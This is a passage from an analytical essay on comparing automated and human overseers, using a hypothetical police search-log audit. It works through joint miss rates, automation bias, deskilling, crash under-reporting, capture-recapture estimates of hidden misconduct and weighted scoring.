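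Somebody must also know what to ask for. A subpostmaster who believed the Post Office's denials had no reason to request Fujitsu's access logs, and an unemployed woman in Michigan might not have guessed that software had averaged her wages. The police force could help by telling each flagged officer which version of the software was used and who can re-run the decision. Officers' victims would not get this notice, so the auditor would also need to check whose searches the software leaves out. If the inspector phoned the contractor to have the senior detectives excluded, and the contractor kept no note of the call, that choice would be as private as a sergeant's favour to a friend and would cover many more searches.

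## When people supervise the automated overseer

Few organisations let an automated overseer act alone. SoundThinking's reviewers listen to each suspected gunshot before the company alerts the police, and the Metropolitan Police says its software only supports the judgement of its staff. Sometimes the law requires human oversight. Gaube and colleagues cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which people must oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. Organisations also want people to handle the cases the machine can't and answer for its mistakes.

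The system in use is therefore usually a machine with a person behind it, and how well each does alone doesn't predict how well they will do together. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, with a random half given access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so someone who saw only its score would have expected it to help them far more.

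### Two overseers who each miss 20%

Suppose the police force buys a better version of its software, which misses 20% of the 200 improper searches. An investigator who reads the log without the software also misses 20%. If the investigator reads every search and the force acts on a flag from either of them, an abuse escapes only when both miss it:

$$\text{joint miss rate} = \text{software's miss rate} \times \text{share of those misses that the investigator also misses}$$

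If the investigator's errors are unrelated to the software's, the investigator misses 20% of the 40 abuses that the software missed, so eight go undetected and the joint miss rate is 4%. But both may miss a search that comes with a convincing false reason, just as Anthropic's testers and its classifier tended to miss the same commands. If the investigator misses half of the 40, the joint miss rate is 10%.

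Reading everything would take about ten full-time jobs, and few forces would pay for that. The investigator is more likely to read only what the software flags, and so would never see the 40 abuses that the software passed. The joint miss rate is then at least 20%, however good the investigator is, and rises to 36% if the investigator also dismisses a fifth of the correct flags.

| What the investigator does | Abuses missed, of 200 | Joint miss rate |
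|---|---|---|
| Reads every search, with errors unrelated to the software's | 8 | 4% |
| Reads every search, but misses half of what the software misses | 20 | 10% |
| Reads only flagged searches and upholds every correct flag | 40 | 20% |
| Reads only flagged searches and dismisses 20% of the correct flags | 72 | 36% |

An investigator who reviews only the searches the software flags can't reduce the number of misses but can reduce the number of false alarms, which may be reason enough to employ one. The arrangement with the lowest miss rate increases false alarms. If the software and the investigator each wrongly flag 1% of the 99,800 proper searches, and their errors are unrelated, the force gets nearly 2,000 false alarms instead of the roughly 1,000 it would get from either alone.

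### Why people check less

The investigator's 20% miss rate comes from working without the software, and it may change once the software is there. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

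Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant has run well for months, operators have even less reason to look closely.

Taking over is harder still, because operators lose skills they don't use and lose track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its state, but someone who has to take over in an emergency may have only seconds. Something unusual has probably gone wrong, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because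 their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge also described checking a computer's decisions as "an impossible task" for operators if the company installed it because it decides better than they do. The operators have no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong, so they can only ask whether a decision looks acceptable.

The police investigator would face similar problems. The software handles the ordinary searches, which teach a person what ordinary police work looks like. The investigator gets the odd ones, such as a detective's search for a car parked outside his own house, and has to judge them with less and less experience of normal searches.

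Bainbridge explains why these problems arise but not how large they are. Later experiments studied two of them. In automation complacency, people check less because they rely on an automated aid, as when a sergeant doesn't review a search because the software passed it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. A sergeant who reviews flags between phone calls is therefore at more risk of complacency than one who only reviews flags.

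*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers were simulating it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

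| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, so the table doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestions. Still, the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, often enough to make a careful radiologist suspicious. Radiologists might rely even more on a product that is nearly always right.

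People may rely on AI less at work than they do in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared real consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier given the physicians' notes did little better than guessing at which consultations had involved the chatbot. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians didn't simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But this test detects general differences between the two sets of notes, so it could easily miss the cases that matter most for oversight, in which a few physicians each accepted one bad suggestion.

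### When the pair beats its better half

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, they divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

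A vendor of software with human review can cite the first figure. A critic can reply, citing the second, that the buyer would do better on average using only the software or only the human reviewers, whichever performs better.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Pairs beat both of their members by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when it was better than people. One set of experiments shows the contrast well, because the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks:

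| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, staff who supervise an automated overseer may be poor at telling when to trust it, because organisations tend to bring one in where they think it outperforms their staff.

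Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a system of AI agents that finds and combines new experiments on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. By October 2026 it had covered 420 papers. Pairs did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, so newer AI hasn't removed the shortfall. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It may also slightly overstate the shortfall, because luck has probably inflated the better performer's score. The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one job.

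In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation between experiments. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested one way of dividing the work. An AI and paid online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was correct on 87.7% of them. Individual workers averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among them got 80.6%.

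The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and Jain and colleagues measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote. Letting the workers decide those 280 sentences produced a net gain of about 30 correct judgments and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Even perfect workers could have raised the accuracy to only 93.5%. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and only about 111 of them were among the 280. It was confident about the other 125, so no worker checked them. The investigator who reads only flags has the same problem, because they can't correct mistakes that aren't flagged.

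Jain and colleagues also varied what the workers saw. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3% when workers saw search results and quoted evidence. Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning made workers more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. The police force could likewise show the investigator the case file but hide the software's suspicion score until the investigator has made a decision.

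Medical trials also suggest that the arrangement matters. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a trial after the one with 50 physicians found a modest improvement from access to a language model. Other studies suggest larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow.

### What legal requirements for human oversight achieve

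In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology policy, examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to algorithms and overrule them at the wrong times. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about errors or bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and both the agency and its vendor can then avoid responsibility for the algorithm's faults.

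*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes some of the evidence, a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen. Participants read case files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. The participants weren't judges, so the effect could be larger or smaller in court. Michigan's fraud findings are closer to real government work, and many of them were wrong even when staff were involved.

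Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public should then be able to review and reject the agency's case. Current policies often just assume that a person will catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should remove human overseers.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly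 by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them drew attention away from the design of the automated system.

Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that poor arrangements can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Suppose the police force makes a sergeant sign off all the searches that the software passes, nearly 99,000 a year, which is more than the sergeant can read. When one turns out to have been run by a detective stalking his ex-wife, the record will show the sergeant's signature beside it. If the force counts this as human error, the software's mistake will also make the human baseline look worse than it is.

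Others propose testing people and machines together. *A Case for Centaur Evaluations* (2025), which uses "centaur" to mean a human and an AI working as one, argues that tests in which the two solve tasks jointly can be more realistic than tests of AI alone, and can directly measure things like whether a person finds the AI's output helpful or can interpret it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, add that developers build what evaluators reward, so if every test pits AI against people, developers will aim to replace people and neglect skills such as knowing when to ask a question. For a system in which an AI decides and a person supervises, Kulveit and colleagues would measure how many errors the person detects and whether they stay attentive.

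Tests of human-AI teams are slow and expensive, and their results vary with the people who take part. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and would keep cheaper tests of AI alone for early screening. An organisation can use team tests even if it doesn't share Kulveit and colleagues' hope that people will keep their jobs, because a fair test might show that adding a person makes the results worse. The first experiment they propose, on software problems, could show this because it tests people alone, AI alone and two kinds of team. Such a test would also supply the evidence that Green wants agencies to have before they rely on a human overseer.

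### How the human baseline shifts after adoption

Once an organisation has used an automated overseer for a few years, it can no longer easily find out how well its people would do the job alone. Some of the people who used to do the job have left, and the rest are out of practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automatic plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

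Suppose the sergeants caught 60 of the 200 abuses a year and the original software caught 140, or 2.3 times as many. Three years later, the force has to decide whether to renew the contract. Officers have learned to attach real case numbers to improper searches, so the software now catches only 110. The force tests its current sergeants without the software, and they catch 30. The software now appears to be 3.7 times as good as people, although it catches fewer abuses than it did originally.

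Two studies of colonoscopy disagree about whether skills fade this quickly. Both tested software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the first, in which Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without the software at four Polish centres that had started using it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect the result.

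Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their measurements before the software arrived. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The figures are the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres:

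| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly differently after using the software than before. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a drop as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. An editorial on a third study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results reassuring too. On this evidence, a few months with an automated aid don't inevitably make people worse, but none of these doctors had worked with the software for a decade or trained with it from the start.

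If skills do fade, the loss can distort even a randomised trial. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have done worse without the software because they had become used to having it. Part of the eight-point advantage would then come from a loss of skill that the software had caused. Zhou notes that nobody can tell whether this happened without checking the design of each trial.

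People in the comparison may also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) had found that AI tools made experienced programmers take 19% longer on tasks in early 2025. That August, it began a new experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Many programmers didn't want to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. The raw results suggested that tasks now took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would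 have helped most.

A baseline can also rise as workers gain practice. The workers at Google DeepMind improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. In the later round, evidence from the AI no longer helped them, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. Practice may also explain part of the gain in Jain and colleagues' best result. They reached 91.3% by giving the low-confidence sentences to workers who had evidence from the AI, compared with 89.3% for workers without it. But the workers without evidence had judged the sentences in the first round, before anyone had much practice. In the last round, workers with no help reached 90.3%.

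### What to measure before the change

An organisation has one chance to measure its people before the machine changes them. The police force should take these measurements before it switches the software on:

- the sergeants' miss rate and false alarm rate on a normal shift, using planted searches that are about as rare as real abuses
- the same two rates for trained investigators with plenty of time
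- the software's rates on the same searches
- the rates of the software and a person together, in the arrangement the force intends to use
- the conditions behind each human figure, so that a later test can match them.

The force should record each reviewer's results separately. If the average falls later, it can then see whether individual sergeants got worse or the best ones left. It should also keep some of the planted searches unused and hidden from the staff and the software vendor. Testing new sergeants on searches of the same difficulty three years later would show how far the baseline had moved.

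A stored test can't show how human reviewers would have responded to new kinds of abuse. To find out, the force could randomly choose a few stations to keep reviewing their logs by hand for the first two or three years. The sergeants there would stay in practice and face the same changes in officers' behaviour as the software. A police force can assign staff to work without AI, whereas METR's volunteers could refuse it. However, these stations will miss abuses that the software would have caught, so the force should decide in advance how large a difference would justify ending the comparison early.

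At the other stations, sergeants could review part of the log without the software every week. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. The weekly reviews would slow the sergeants' loss of skill and provide a regular measurement of the human baseline.

The force also needs to know whether reviewers notice when the software misses an improper search. It could plant improper searches among those the software has passed and count how many the reviewers find. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The force can reduce this risk by telling reviewers after each test which searches were planted, so that they don't mistake these for the software's real misses.

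## Correcting the comparison for misconduct that leaves no record

The police force can use planted searches to measure how often each overseer misses an abuse, but not how often the overseers abuse their own position. It mostly depends on its misconduct records for that, and people who knowingly break the rules try to stay out of those records.

Suppose reviewers may open an officer's personnel file only when a search looks suspicious. The force has recorded 4 improper openings per 1,000 shifts by its sergeants, and 20 by the software in the same amount of reviewing (invented figures). The software has no motive, but its instructions forbid these openings, so the force counts them as abuses too. Going by the records, the software appears to commit abuses five times as often as the sergeants.

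However, nearly every file the software opens leaves an entry in a log, while a sergeant can use a colleague's login or ask a clerk to read a file aloud. The sergeants' capture probability, *p*, is therefore probably much lower. If an overseer commits 100 abuses and *p* is 0.2, about 20 of them end up on record. Working backwards from the record gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{recorded rate}}{p}$$

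If *p* is 0.95 for the software, its true rate is 20/0.95, or about 21. The sergeants' true rate is 4/*p*, which is higher than 21 only if their *p* is below about 0.19. So the sergeants are worse than the software only if fewer than about one in five of their abuses come to light.

The formula assumes that every recorded abuse really happened, so the force should first remove accusations that turned out to be false. The formula also uses the same *p* for every kind of abuse. A sergeant who opens his ex-wife's file every night is more likely to get caught than one who opens a file once and sells what he reads, so the force should estimate *p* separately for each kind if it has enough cases.

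Better recording can make the safer overseer look worse. If the sergeants' *p* is 0.1, their true rate is 40, and replacing them with the software would cut abuse by nearly half while multiplying recorded abuse by five. Even without the software, if the force made it impossible to share logins and *p* rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the sergeants' recorded abuses would rise from 4 to 36 with no change in their behaviour. A chief constable judged on recorded misconduct would therefore have a good reason not to prevent login sharing.

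### Crashes that human drivers don't report

Researchers comparing self-driving cars with human drivers have had to deal with this problem. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report their automated cars' crashes, and until June 2025 this included any physical contact. Crashes between human drivers usually enter official data only if the police file a report.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied these reports in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. From July 2021 to December 2024, driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's raw crash rate was therefore over 80% higher.

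To correct for this, Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on it. Only 64 of the 372 crashes qualified, even with the doubtful ones included. With only those counted, Waymo's rate fell to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. The judgments are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if people would have reported 203 of the 372 crashes (55%), and the researchers put the share at 17%.

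Waymo instead corrects the human figures. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The 3.77 includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that never reach police records, which amounts to dividing the police-reported rate by a *p* of 0.68. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.57, still nearly four times Waymo's. Since *p* can't be higher than 1, no estimate of human under-reporting could reverse this result.

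The 32% comes from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023). The estimate relies heavily on a 2009–2010 survey of about 2,300 households that had recently had a crash. The survey recorded only the respondents' injuries in detail, so Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the unreported rate by 1.51 to allow for other injured people in the car. Waymo therefore uses a national figure, based largely on an old survey, to correct crash rates from five urban areas in the 2020s, and it acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from place to place. This adds uncertainty to the size of the 82% reduction Waymo reports, but not to its direction.

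Another approach is to compare only outcomes that are almost always recorded. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 34% of minor crash injuries go unreported, but none of the most severe injuries do. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying its comparison of all police-reported crashes, partly because California's records undercount crashes that only damage property, and now concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments. This approach wouldn't work as well for misconduct. A serious crash is harder to hide than a minor one, but an officer who sells addresses to a criminal has more reason to hide it than one who looks up a neighbour.

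### Gaps in the machine's record

The companies write their own accounts of crashes and leave things out. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from all the companies that file them. The written account didn't mention the airbag in at least 18% of the crashes where a form recorded that one had gone off, and didn't mention the police in at least 46% of those where the form named a police agency.

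Teoh and colleagues counted every recorded airbag deployment as reportable, so the missing airbags wouldn't have misled them. Other omissions, though, could have made Waymo's corrected rate too low. The wording of an account can also mislead. In 26 crashes, the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model, working from the written accounts, identified this in only seven.

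Companies also fill in the same form differently. When a car has no driver, Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator, but its former competitor Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that 455 of the 456 crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's. A researcher who assumed these were all the driverless crashes would leave out Cruise, which shut down its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

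Waymo's injury rate would reach the human rate only if its records contained about 18% or less of its injury crashes, or 26% or less if police records contained every injury crash involving human drivers. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that any of its injury crashes are missing, because the law requires it to report them and its cars' sensors detect collisions. The omissions Jang found are mostly of details rather than whole crashes, so they are far from enough to reverse the finding that Waymo's injury rate is lower.

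The police force's comparison is much closer, so it needs to check the software's *p* of 0.95. The log might miss files that the contractor's engineers open, or lose a day's entries in an outage. Flock's critic van Pelt reported that its logs left out blocked searches. The sergeants are worse than the software if

$$\frac{4}{p_{\text{sergeants}}} > \frac{20}{p_{\text{software}}}, \quad \text{or} \quad p_{\text{sergeants}} < 0.2 \times p_{\text{software}}$$

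If the software's log records half of its abuses, its true rate is 40, and the sergeants are worse only if their *p* is below 0.10.

### Two channels and the cases both miss

The force can estimate how much abuse it hasn't found if it has two independent ways of finding it. Suppose complaints reveal 30 abuses in a year, an audit finds 20, and six cases are on both lists. Complaints therefore revealed six of the audit's 20 cases, or 30%. If they reveal 30% of all abuses, the 30 known from complaints imply a total of

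$$\frac{30 \times 20}{6} = 100$$

The two lists together contain 44 different abuses, so another 56 remain hidden. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, likewise divides the observed number by the capture probability to get the total.

An overlap of six cases is so small that chance matters a great deal. Even if everything else is right, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 250.

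A bigger problem is that the two channels may not be independent. Suppose the force replaces complaints with software that reads the same file-access log as the auditors. There are 200 abuses, but in half of them the sergeant used someone else's login or asked a clerk, so the log contains nothing suspicious. Of the other 100, the software finds 30 and the auditors find 20, with six on both lists. The estimate is again 100, which matches the number of abuses detectable from the log but is only half the real total.

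Two channels can also overlap too much because both find the blatant cases. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of cancer registries, where death certificates and hospital records are both more likely to include severe cases. If the force's two lists had 15 cases in common, the estimate would fall to 40. If the auditors skipped anyone already under investigation and only two cases overlapped, it would rise to 300. Two lists give the force three counts, all of which it needs to estimate the total and each channel's catch rate, so it can't also test whether the channels are independent. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) therefore stresses the design of the lists.

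The crash survey that Blincoe and colleagues used shows how badly the method can undercount. For every 100 vehicles damaged in crashes that caused only property damage, respondents said they had reported about 64 to the police, 79 to insurers, 58 to both and 15 to neither. Someone with only the police and insurance lists would have seen about 85 vehicles and estimated a total of 87, which accounts for only two of the 15 unreported ones. The estimate is too low because people who call the police after a crash usually tell their insurer too.

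Capture-recapture has also been used to count people killed by US police. Ball and Lum (2015), in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, discuss an official study that used a Justice Department list and an FBI list. It estimated that the Justice Department's list covered only 34% to 49% of deaths during arrest and that 28% of police homicides were on neither list. Ball and Lum argue that the true number is probably much greater. It would be if killings on one list were more likely to be on the other. The Justice Department later searched open sources such as news reports, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *BJS Releases Arrest-Related Deaths Program* reports that this alone identified most police homicides. The police force could likewise look outside its own systems, for example through a confidential helpline for officers' former partners.

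### Staged abuses and anonymous answers

The force can measure *p* more directly by staging abuses. It could ask trusted sergeants to improperly open 50 fictitious personnel files, then count how many of these intrusions its normal procedures record as misconduct. If they record ten, *p* is about 0.2, though chance alone means it could be from 0.10 to 0.34. The sergeants' true rate would then be between 12 and 40 abuses per 1,000 shifts, which still doesn't settle whether they are worse than the software. The staged abuses should include borrowed logins and requests to clerks. If the testers hide less carefully than real offenders do, the estimate of *p* will be too high.

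A police force can survey sergeants anonymously about unrecorded abuses, but many won't trust a promise of anonymity. A method called randomised response protects them better. Each sergeant secretly tosses a coin and answers "yes" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the sergeant truthfully answers whether they have improperly opened a file in the past year. Nobody can tell whether any one person's "yes" is an admission, but the force can still estimate the total. If 116 of 200 sergeants answer "yes", about 100 of those answers are due to heads. The other 16 come from the roughly 100 who tossed tails, so about 16% of sergeants have improperly opened a file.

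The coin adds so much noise that the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 30%. The survey also counts sergeants rather than abuses, and some sergeants may lie even with the coin's protection. The software can't answer a survey, but the force could ask the contractor's engineers whether they have ever changed its settings without recording the change.

### Speeding tickets just below a higher fine

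Researchers can sometimes detect misconduct by how it distorts ordinary records, even if each record looks normal. In many US states, the fine for speeding jumps at certain speeds, and officers commonly do drivers a favour by writing down a speed just below the jump. In most of Florida, the fine jumps for drivers going more than 9 miles an hour over the limit.

The number of tickets should fall smoothly as speeds rise, because fewer people drive 15 miles an hour over the limit than 10. Conversable Economist's *Leniency in Speeding Tickets* (2017) covers about a million tickets that some 1,300 Florida Highway Patrol officers wrote between 2005 and 2015. But more than 30% of them were for exactly 9 miles an hour over the limit, according to Quartz's *New research shows racial bias*.

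The size of this spike shows roughly how many favours officers did. Suppose an officer writes 200 tickets, and 60 of them are for exactly 9 miles an hour over the limit, when six would be expected from the numbers at other speeds. The officer has probably reduced the speed on about 54 tickets, though nobody can tell which 54. If the spike came from drivers deliberately staying just below the jump, every officer on the same road should have a similar one.

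Officers have discretion to reduce the speed they write on a ticket, but basing that decision on a driver's race is misconduct. In an early version of the research, 35% of white drivers' tickets were for exactly 9 miles an hour over the limit, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. Part of this gap arose because officers in some areas are more lenient to everyone. The published version, *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021), estimated that 42% of officers discriminated. The method misses leniency towards drivers whom officers let go without a ticket.

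The police force could look for similar spikes. If sergeants must report any officer who searches for the same car three times without a case number, an unusual number of officers with exactly two such searches on record would suggest that sergeants are protecting them. If the software flags scores of 70 or more, a cluster of searches scoring 68 or 69 would suggest that officers have learned the threshold.

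### When *p* stays unknown

If none of these methods gives a reliable value for *p*, the force should report the range of plausible values and the break-even point at which the verdict changes. With 4 recorded abuses per 1,000 shifts, the possibilities include:

| Sergeants' *p* | Their true abuses per 1,000 shifts | Compared with the software's 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | Better |
| 0.19 | 21 | About the same |
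| 0.10 | 40 | Worse |
| 0.05 | 80 | Worse |

A reader who thinks about half of abuses come to light can then reach a different conclusion from one who thinks only a tenth do, and both can see what evidence would change their minds. A single corrected figure would not show them the assumption behind it.

The true rate grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so a vendor could make sergeants look as bad as it liked by claiming that they hide nearly all their misconduct. The vendor should have to give evidence for its value of *p*. Norris and Armstrong's observations of control rooms show that voyeurism can be common where complaints are rare, but they can't be used to estimate *p* for sergeants reading a search log thirty years later.

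### Failures repeated across every copy

Even accurate rates don't show whether an overseer's failures are scattered or all of the same kind. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its robotaxis had trouble with floods, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Human drivers misjudge floods too, but Waymo's cars all run the same software, so they are likely to share a weakness.

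Missing the same kind of misconduct every time matters a great deal when one person breaks the rules repeatedly. Suppose a detective improperly looks up his ex-wife ten times, and a different sergeant reviews each search. Each sergeant misses 70% of improper searches. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The software misses only 30% of improper searches, but suppose these are always the same kind, such as searches with a real case number attached. If 30% of such detectives always attach a real case number, the software never catches that 30%, while the sergeants fail to catch about 3% of all such detectives.

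This is the opposite of what the miss rates suggest. But the sergeants have this advantage only if their mistakes are unrelated, and they would lose it if an inspector had told all of them to ignore detectives. The force should therefore report the share of offenders that each overseer never catches, as well as the share of searches it misses.

### Five measures and no single score

The force now has five things to compare: missed harm, false alarms, misconduct, traceability and repeated failures. The table compares the software alone with sergeants working under the reforms described earlier, which included a full minute for each search. A complete version would have a column for every option, including the software with an investigator. The misconduct figure for sergeants assumes that *p* is 0.10. For repeated failures, the table gives the number of abuses that one reviewer's blind spot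 or one software fault could hide if every offender exploited it. With 40 sergeants sharing the work equally, one sergeant's blind spot could hide about five of the 200 abuses. The marks out of ten are examples of what a committee might award.

| Measure | Sergeants after reform | Software alone | Marks (sergeants, software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuses missed, of 200 a year | 50 | 60 | 8, 7 |
| False alarms a year | 800 | 1,000 | 6, 5 |
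| Overseer's own abuses per 1,000 shifts | 40 (range 8 to 80) | 21 | 3, 6 |
| Decisions an outsider can reconstruct | 40% | 80% | 4, 8 |
| Abuses that one fault could hide | 5 | 200 | 9, 2 |

Committees often turn such marks into a single score by giving each measure a weight and adding up the results. With equal weights, the sergeants win by 6.0 to 5.6. The head of the anti-corruption unit might care most about misconduct and traceability, while the head of security worries more about one fault letting everything through:

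| Weights for the five measures, in the same order | Sergeants' score | Software's score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Anti-corruption: 20%, 10%, 30%, 30%, 10% | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Security: 30%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 7.3 | 4.8 |

All three use the same evidence, so the force could argue about whether the software is "better" when the disagreement is about what matters most. A single score also doesn't show how uncertain *p* is. If *p* is 0.50 instead of 0.10, the sergeants commit 8 abuses per 1,000 shifts and might get 8 marks for conduct instead of 3. Their score with the anti-corruption weights would then rise to 6.7, higher than the software's.

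Adding up marks also lets good results on one measure make up for terrible results on another. The force may decide to reject any overseer in which a single fault could hide all 200 abuses, however good its records are. It should set such limits separately from the weights and include both in the terms it writes down before the trial.

### A trial of both overseers

The force could begin with a three-month trial in which the software reviews every search but nobody in the force sees its flags. The sergeants would carry on as usual, so every search would get two independent verdicts. Outside investigators would then check everything that either overseer flagged, along with a random sample of what both passed, without knowing which overseer had flagged what. They would also need permission to disclose a flag immediately if it suggested that someone was in danger.

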